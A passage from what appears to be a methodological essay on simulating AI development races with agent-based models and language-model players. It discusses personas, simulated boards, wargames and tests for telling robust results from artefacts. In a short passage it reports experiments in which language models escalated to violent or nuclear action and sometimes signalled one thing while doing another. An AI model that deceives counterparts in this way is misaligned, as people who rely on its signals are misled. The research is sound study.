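|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Cautious (steps 1–2) | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Moderate (steps 3–4) | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| Risk-seeking (steps 5–6) | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |

Companies in the lead were the most careful when the models had no persona or a cautious one, which fits the idea that companies take risks when they fall behind. They were the least careful when the persona was moderate or risk-seeking. The authors doubt that being ahead made them less careful, because playing Unsafe also puts a company ahead, as it did in the human experiment.

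Once GPT-5.4-nano had a persona, its position hardly affected its choices. It played Unsafe in at most about 3% of decisions as a cautious executive and in at least 99% as a risk-seeking one. If a modeller drew one of these two executives at random to make each decision, the company would play Unsafe about half the time. That rate would follow from the personas and the draw, so the modeller would learn nothing from it about how executives settle a disagreement.

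*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate boards voting on 154 business proposals, some of which contained a fatal flaw. All members of a board had the same persona and voted separately, and the majority decided. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, while boards that were sceptical of AI approved 14.9%. Both kinds of board approved 97.5% of the sound proposals.

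The sceptical persona stressed verification and human oversight, which is close to an instruction to look for flaws. Majority voting among copies can also exaggerate any tendency the persona creates. If five copies each had a 60% chance of approving a proposal and voted independently, the majority would approve it 68% of the time. Mao and colleagues treat the models as a way to compare conditions, not as faithful imitations of people.

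Modellers can base disagreement between simulated players on something better than a label. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) builds virtual chief executives from real leaders' communications and compares their moral judgements with those of human participants. This at least ties each persona to a real person, although leaders may decide differently in private than their public writing suggests.

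Another option is to give every executive the same neutral description but different information. The head of safety might see the test results and the chief executive the sales forecast, so that any disagreement would come from what they knew. This requires a separate copy of the model for each executive, because a single copy playing everyone would see all the information. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) simulates a chief executive with several advisers but leaves separate copies for future work.

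### Companies and states

In a proof-of-concept simulation from May 2026, language models play the companies that developed them. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek-Chat plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, in which companies can exchange short messages and take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, weakening a competitor or lobbying their government. Panels of three models check the proposed actions, score the results and adjust the attitudes of the American and Chinese governments.

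The design is promising for simulating divided states, because companies compete with each other while influencing their own country. But each company is a unitary actor, and the governments make no moves. None of the actions corresponds to Safe or Unsafe. The runs lasted only three turns, and companies always reported their actions truthfully.

Companies' behavior also varied with the scoring. They concentrated on acquiring resources when the score rewarded that, and showed more restraint when it gave more weight to the panel's view of their conduct. Each company was always played by the same model, so a difference between two companies could come from their models or their starting values. Having Claude play OpenAI in some runs would help separate these causes.

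*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) compared the decisions of six models with those of groups of American MBA students in four exercises, which covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. The models received the same briefings and options as the students. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round.

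The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, which is about the same as the models' second-round agreement.

The set-up may explain much of the fall. The students discussed the results of the first round before making their second choices. Under the published prompt, one model instead decides for all the actors in both rounds, apparently in a single reply, so it has no results to respond to. The comparison also lacks a measure of how often two groups of students would agree, which would show how much agreement to expect from a good model.

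The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation and seldom used adversarial arguments, even though both they and the students chose harsher actions in the second round. This could seriously limit their use in representing a faction determined to win a race.

Language models behaved more aggressively in other experiments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes 2024 experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which five older models acted as national decision-makers. All of them escalated at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which loosely inspired the company simulation, newer models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and sometimes signalled one thing while doing another. The experiments differ in their models, prompts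 and available actions, so they don't show whether language models in general are peaceful or aggressive.

### What argument and negotiation add

Despite these problems, language models can represent how people in organisations persuade each other, make threats, strike deals and sometimes invent a solution that nobody had listed as an option. Fixed rules leave this behaviour out.

In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two players repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. Four models each played 20 games of every version.

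| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown length, no messages | 81.3% |
| Two players who know the game lasts ten rounds, no messages | 100% |

In some of the games with messages, GPT-5 proposed that players announce any attack one round in advance, which would rule out surprise attacks. A strategy like Conditionally Safe could never propose such a rule. The equivalent in a race might be an agreement between developers to give notice before abandoning a safety test.

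Fewer wars occurred when players could exchange messages, but the entire reduction came in the first round, before anyone had read a message. First-round wars fell from 51 to 33, while later wars stayed at one. This timing suggests that the models were responding either to the prompt's mention of messages or to the prospect of exchanging them later. A version that promised messages but never delivered them would show whether the messages themselves helped to prevent wars in later rounds.

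Adding a third player made war more likely partly because there was one more player who could attack. If each model had attacked as readily as it did against one rival, and the players had chosen independently, the share of games with wars would have risen from 65% to about 71%. The actual share was about ten points higher because the models behaved differently with two rivals. Most of that change came from Claude Sonnet, which had no wars in the two-player game without messages but had them in 30% of three-player games.

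Chupilkin also recorded the reasons the models wrote before each move. These reasons can suggest explanations to test, but Chupilkin warns that they are generated text and don't directly show how a model decides. Chupilkin also warns that the players are not state leaders or bureaucracies, and recommends using such games to explore mechanisms and generate hypotheses.

The bargains struck within a divided developer might be the most useful result of such a simulation. For example, a simulated head of safety might accept one launch in return for the right to stop the next. The modeller could then add that deal to the basic race game as a fixed rule and check whether the race goes differently from one in which a single decision-maker is simply more cautious.

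## Telling robust results from products of the design

Whether a new rule changes a simulated race may depend on details that nobody thought important. In the example of factions whose influence changes, a short delay did more damage than a long one only because influence dropped at the slightest gap. Modellers disagree about how to separate such products of the design from results about the world, partly because they disagree about what simulations are for.

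### Explanation, prediction and agreement

Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, distinguishes explanation from prediction and gives sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. He also argues that theories often come before data and guide what researchers collect. A race model could guide data collection in this way. If a simulated safety faction loses influence whenever its developer falls behind, researchers have a reason to record who could block a launch and when that changed.

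*Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) replies that playing down prediction goes against centuries of scientific practice. It attributes Epstein's view to a mistaken fear that agent-based models need defending against the complaint that they don't forecast events.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because a model can make testable predictions without forecasting history. A race model that explains unsafe play by shifts in influence should predict what a team will do when an experimenter moves the veto from one member to another, even if it can't predict the year in which someone builds AGI. It is hard to see what the model explains if it makes no predictions of this kind.

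Modellers who lack data often look for agreement between models instead. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. The philosopher Michael Weisberg later described this method, called *robustness analysis*, more precisely. The modeller finds a result that the models share, identifies the structure that produces it, and then states that where this structure is present and nothing interferes, the result follows.

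Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not in itself evidence about the world. If one of the models is known to be true, any result they all share is also true. But if all of them are false, the shared result may come from a shared simplification. For example, ten race models might use different copying rules but all give the whole prize to the leader, however small the lead. All ten could then have a dilemma zone, even though dividing the prize according to speed can remove it.

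Levins replied that the comparison is meant to separate conclusions that depend on the models' common core from those that depend on their simplifications. This claim is more modest and easier to defend. The ten models would show that the dilemma zone doesn't depend on the copying rule, but evidence that the leader takes everything in real AI markets would have to come from outside the models.

### Errors and artefacts

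Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, distinguish *core assumptions*, which the modeller considers important for the model's purpose, from *accessory assumptions*, which are there only because the program would not run without them. An artefact is a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the modeller wrongly believes to be harmless. In their example, a model's main result disappears when the square cells of its grid are replaced with hexagonal ones. Under this definition, a result stops being an artefact once somebody discovers that an accessory assumption caused it.

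An *error*, by contrast, is a mismatch between what the program does and what its author thinks it does. Galán and colleagues give computer arithmetic as one example. Computers usually store numbers in binary with limited precision, so a program can calculate 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 as slightly less than zero.

Rounding error could also decide a race. Suppose the Unsafe speed is 1.2 and two developers each play Safe once and Unsafe twice, so both advance 3.4 steps. In standard double-precision arithmetic, a program that adds the moves one at a time puts the developer that began with Safe at 3.4000000000000004 and the developer that ended with Safe at 3.4. If any lead wins the whole prize, the program turns a tie into a win. The problem never appears at the usual speed of 1.5, because binary represents halves exactly, so a programmer who tested only that speed would miss it.

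Artefacts can first enter when a modeller turns a verbal theory into exact rules. A theory that developers imitate successful rivals, for example, leaves the modeller to decide how many rivals a developer looks at, over what period it compares earnings, and how often it copies the wrong one. Whether an assumption is core depends on the research question. The winner-takes-all prize is core in a study of patent races, but probably accessory in a study of how factions settle disagreements. Modellers should therefore list their core assumptions before they see any results, because afterwards it is tempting to reclassify as core whichever assumption turned out to matter.

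### A norm that lasted a hundred generations

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published an influential simulation of social norms in 1986. It has 20 agents, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. An agent defects if its boldness exceeds the chance of being seen, which varies at random. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other agents loses 1. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The punisher then loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. After every four rounds, the agents with the most points leave more copies of themselves, with occasional mutations.

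Because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, Axelrod expected the norm against defection to collapse. He then added a *metanorm*, under which agents also punish those who see a defection and don't punish it. He ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm became established every time. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

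In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt both versions and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm collapses without the metanorm. The table shows the results with the metanorm.

| Change to Axelrod's metanorm simulation | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| None, first 100 generations | It held in almost every run |
| None, up to a million generations | It usually collapsed |
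| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | It collapsed much sooner, and the collapse was more lasting |
| Costs and penalties under the metanorm divided by ten | It collapsed quickly and did not recover |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | It held in almost every run |
| Agents reproduce by random tournament | It collapsed quickly in nearly every run |

In a random tournament, the program picks two agents and copies the one that earned more. This fits the idea that success breeds imitation just as well as Axelrod's own rule does. Under his rule, an agent left two copies if it earned at least one standard deviation above the average, and none if it earned at least one standard deviation below.

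A stronger temptation to defect protects the norm. When almost nobody defects, vengeful agents have nobody to punish and earn the same as forgiving ones, so vengefulness can drift downwards by chance. If somebody defects while vengefulness is low, the defection goes unpunished and the norm collapses. A larger gain from defecting makes agents slightly bolder, so they defect more often. Agents who fail to punish are then caught more often, which keeps vengefulness high. Frequent mutations have a similar effect because they keep producing defections. Random tournaments make reproduction depend more on chance, which increases the drift.

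The payoffs made this harder to see. In one round, an agent could gain 3 by defecting, but could lose up to 171 in punishments for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Dividing the metanorm's costs and penalties by ten seems more realistic, since people who grumble at a latecomer seldom grumble as much at colleagues who said nothing.

Five successes in five runs were also weak evidence. If the norm held in only 55% of runs, five out of five would still happen about one time in twenty. More runs of the same length would not have revealed the main problem, because the norm holds for the first 100 generations and its later collapse shows only in longer runs.

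It is less clear which of the two periods matters. Galan and Izquierdo point out that such a model does not specify how much real time a generation represents. If developers race only once, the early generations may matter more, and the same applies to the long-run results of the basic race game. But this would only partly support Axelrod's conclusion, because the choice of reproduction rule affected results most in the short run.

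The starting conditions, which Axelrod thought important, have no effect on the long-run averages, because mutation can take the population from any state to any other. *Axelrod's metanorms models* notes that they would matter if the mutation rate were exactly zero, because a population of identical agents could then never change. The simulated zealot that made every developer Safe relied on a copying rule without mutation. Galan and Izquierdo do not blame Axelrod, because the computing power their analysis needed did not exist in 1986.

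### The garbage can that moved in lockstep

A second case is *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972), which describes organisations whose members have unclear preferences, poorly understand how their own work produces results, and come and go. People, problems and ready-made solutions move around until some of them meet at an occasion for a decision, such as a committee meeting. The resulting decision sometimes solves a problem, but often it is made "by oversight" and solves nothing. The theory divides an actor radically, because it has no factions with fixed aims and no rule for combining them.

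The accompanying computer model had 10 participants, 10 occasions for decisions and 20 problems. One of its best-known results was that the same people kept meeting the same problems without solving them.

Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the program and found that its agents "move in lockstep patterns". They concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, explain that this happens because, at each step, every participant and problem goes to the occasion that came closest to a decision in the step before. The same measure applies to all of them, so they tend to arrive and leave together. The program could also record decisions at occasions that everyone had left.

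Johan Olsen, one of the model's three creators, replied that they chose this design because it conveys how members of an organisation keep running into the same problems. He thereby defended the program as an illustration but conceded that its result was built into its assumptions.

Fioretti and Lomi accepted the criticism and built a new version in which people, problems, solutions and occasions move about a grid at random. About 63% of participants' encounters with problems were still with ones they had met before, compared with 13% for occasions and 16% for solutions. The new version supported five of the original simulation's eight conclusions. It did not support the claims that the most important problems get solved first, that the most and least important occasions are the ones most often left unused, or that the effects of hierarchy and specialisation cannot be separated.

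Some of the five results that survived testing are more informative than others. In the new version, most decisions solve nothing, whatever the settings, because a decision by oversight needs three things to meet in one place while solving a problem needs four. This result is extremely robust because it follows almost directly from the assumption of random movement, so we learn little about organisations from it.

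Bendor and Shotts (2012), in *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory*, built garbage-can models that produce testable predictions. These predictions depend on how much members' preferences conflict, what members pay attention to and how often they make mistakes. Factions add conflicting preferences to a race model, so these predictions may be easier to adapt to a divided developer than the original theory.

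The teams in a simulated developer could also act in lockstep. If every team works on whatever task is nearest completion, a developer modelled as ten teams will behave like a unitary one. Average results would not show this, so the modeller would have to record each team's choices and count how often they differ.

### Rival decision rules and the historical record

Masad's doctoral dissertation, *Agents in Conflict*, compares simulations with historical events, whereas the first two cases compare them with other simulations. He starts from two established models of international conflict, the International Interaction Game and the Expected Utility Model. In each, he keeps the rules for how states interact and replaces only the rule by which a state decides. He then sets up the variants with historical data, runs them and compares the outcomes with what happened.

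A version of the International Interaction Game with states that were not fully rational explained the record about as well as the version with rational states. A version of the Expected Utility Model based on Thomas Schelling's theory of coercion explained the record better than the original model.

In the first model, two decision rules fit the data equally well, so the data cannot be used to tell which one states use. A modeller who had tried only the rational version might have taken its fit as support for rationality. The better fit in the second model favours the coercion theory, but only among the variants Masad tried and with the interaction rules he kept. He lists more statistical controls as future work.

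His method would suit a divided race model well, because a modeller could keep the race unchanged and replace a single leader with a council or a veto. The obstacle is that the race to AGI is at best one case and has not finished, whereas historians have documented many international crises.

### Five tests on one claim

The tests below use a single claim about the earlier factions, that a careful developer can switch to Unsafe when its safety faction loses influence. As before, the speed faction puts the setback risk at 0.6, and the developer plays Safe if its combined estimate is above 0.778. The safety faction now puts the risk at 0.8 or more. It starts with 65% of the influence and loses some when the developer falls behind.

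The modeller should first run cases with known answers. If one faction has all the influence, the developer must make exactly the same moves as a unitary developer with that faction's belief. With selection strength at zero, a new strategy should take over a population of 100 in 1% of runs, so 10,000 runs should produce about 100 takeovers, give or take 20. Galán and colleagues recommend testing such extreme cases and rewriting the program in another language.

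A second programmer should then write a program from the written description without seeing the first one. If the results differ, one program contains an error or the description is ambiguous or incomplete. For instance, "when the developer falls behind" might refer to the end of the previous round or to the point after the current move. Galan and Izquierdo found such a gap in Axelrod's paper, which doesn't specify what happens when all agents earn the same. The rule a programmer chooses for that case can significantly change the long-run results.

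**Parameter sensitivity.** Next, the modeller varies the numbers. Suppose the safety faction's influence could fall to between 45% and 65%. If the faction's estimate of the risk stays at 0.9, the developer switches to Unsafe in 71% of cases, so the claim looks robust. But if the estimate also varies, evenly between 0.8 and 1, the developer switches in only 27% of cases. At low estimates the developer plays Unsafe from the start, and at high ones it often stays Safe despite the faction's loss of influence. Changing one number at a time can hide this, so it is better to draw them all at random together.

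The percentage also depends on the range. If the estimate varies only between 0.85 and 0.95, the percentage rises from 27% to 47%, even though the model is the same. A modeller should therefore justify the ranges and report them with the result.

**Swapping structural rules.** Some choices are not numbers. The table repeats the wider calculation for four aggregation rules, with percentages rounded.

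| Aggregation rule | Unsafe from the start | Switches from Safe to Unsafe | Stays Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 37% | 27% | 37% |
| Average of the odds | 23% | 15% | 62% |
| Safety faction can veto Unsafe | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Speed faction can veto Safe | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The claim holds for some beliefs under either average, but never under a fixed veto, because influence then has no effect on the choice. The modeller should therefore state it as a claim about developers whose factions share a decision.

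A unitary developer with the same starting belief never switches moves in this example, so the change in influence causes all of the switching. A fair comparison also includes a stronger baseline, the unitary strategy that plays Unsafe whenever it is behind. The faction model has to correctly predict something that this strategy misses, such as a change of move after several safety staff resign while the race is level.

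**Prediction of new data.** Finally, the modeller fixes every setting and predicts data that were not used to choose them. Someone else should hold the data if possible, as the contractor did in the DARPA test of StateSim. If the modeller splits an existing data set, all the moves from a race must stay on the same side of the split, because the two players respond to each other and half of their moves would help predict the other half.

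The prediction also has to outperform simple alternatives. In the team experiment with a transferable veto, the simplest alternative is that the transfer changes nothing. If the veto passes from a speed-minded member to a safety-minded one, the faction model with the fitted noise predicts that Safe play will rise from 45% to only 53%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, experimenters would need about 600 independent decisions under each arrangement.

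### Seventy-two designs

A full simulation of divided developers involves several structural choices at once. The illustration below varies four of them.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | Average of probabilities, average of odds, safety veto, speed veto |
| How setback risk builds up | In proportion to Unsafe rounds, separately in each Unsafe round, or in full after any Unsafe play |
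| How developers copy each other between races | The basic game's rule or a random tournament |
| What removes a leader | A setback, falling behind, or chance |

Each new leader shifts influence towards one of the factions, and developers copy the risk estimates of more successful developers. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 designs. For each design, the modeller draws 1,000 sets of parameters, such as the speed advantage and the factions' beliefs. The modeller runs each set with 50 *random seeds*, the numbers that start the computer's sequence of chance events. That makes 50,000 runs per design and 3.6 million in total.

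The unitary baseline adds another 1.2 million runs. It has no factions or turnover, but the single belief that matches a divided developer depends on the aggregation rule, so the baseline still needs 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 designs. If a run takes a tenth of a second, all 4.8 million take about 133 hours on one processor core, or a little over eight hours on sixteen. Language models would need far more computation. Even if each of the original 3.6 million runs were only a nine-round race between two developers with two factions each, simulating the factions would take about 130 million prompts.

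With fifty seeds, a modeller can estimate how often one set of parameters leads to an Unsafe finish only to within about 14 percentage points. More seeds would narrow that margin, but if the parameters largely decide the outcome, the computing time is better spent on new sets of parameters. Runs with and without factions should use the same parameters and, as far as possible, the same chance events, so that a chance setback doesn't look like an effect of internal politics.

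Some of the designs are duplicates. Under a fixed veto, a shift in influence changes nothing, so the rule for removing the leader has no effect. The 36 designs with a veto therefore reduce to 12, which leaves 48 distinct designs. If changing the removal rule affects a developer with a fixed veto, the program contains an error. A developer with a veto should also match its unitary baseline exactly.

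### Reading the results

When a result appears in only some designs, finding the choice that separates them from the rest is more useful than counting them. If divided developers race more dangerously than their baselines in all 36 designs with averaging and in none with a veto, the result depends on the aggregation rule, which is worth knowing. If the effect instead appears only in the 24 designs where risk grows in proportion to Unsafe rounds, the likely cause is the loophole that lets a developer win with one Unsafe round at the end. An effect that appears under one copying rule and vanishes under the other is probably an artefact, unless there is evidence about how developers imitate each other.

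If the modeller tests each of the 72 designs at the usual 5% level and internal division makes no difference in any of them, about four will still seem to show an effect by chance. A modeller who picks out the interesting designs afterwards could easily publish those four.

A result is robust if it keeps the same direction in every design that contains the mechanism, across parameter ranges the modeller justified beforehand, and disappears when the modeller removes the mechanism. It should also differ from a fair unitary baseline by more than chance. The modeller should be able to explain why it happens, as Galan and Izquierdo could with the drifting vengefulness, because an explanation suggests where the result will fail. The size of the effect may vary a good deal between designs, so a claim such as "turnover makes rivals less careful when they can foresee it" could be robust even if no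 single percentage is.

An average across designs is a poor summary because it depends on which designs the modeller included. In the table of aggregation rules, the developer switches in 27%, 15%, 0% and 0% of cases, which average about 10%, a rate that none of the rules produces. Leaving out the speed veto would raise the average to 14%, and adding a third averaging rule would change it again, although nothing about real companies would be different. Weighting the designs equally also treats them as equally likely to be true, but the modeller chose them because they were easy to program and worth comparing.

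Weighting the results would require evidence of how developers make decisions. If company records showed that four in five developers let their safety staff block a launch and the rest averaged probabilities, the weighted average would be about 5%. Without such records, reporting the range from 0% to 27% and the design choice that causes it is more honest.

Orzack and Sober's objection would still apply even if all 72 designs agreed, because the designs share every assumption the modeller did not vary. In this illustration, every design gives the whole prize to the leader, however small the lead. Adding a version of each design that divides the prize according to speed would double the number of designs to 144, and would probably test the results more severely than adding a dozen new copying rules.
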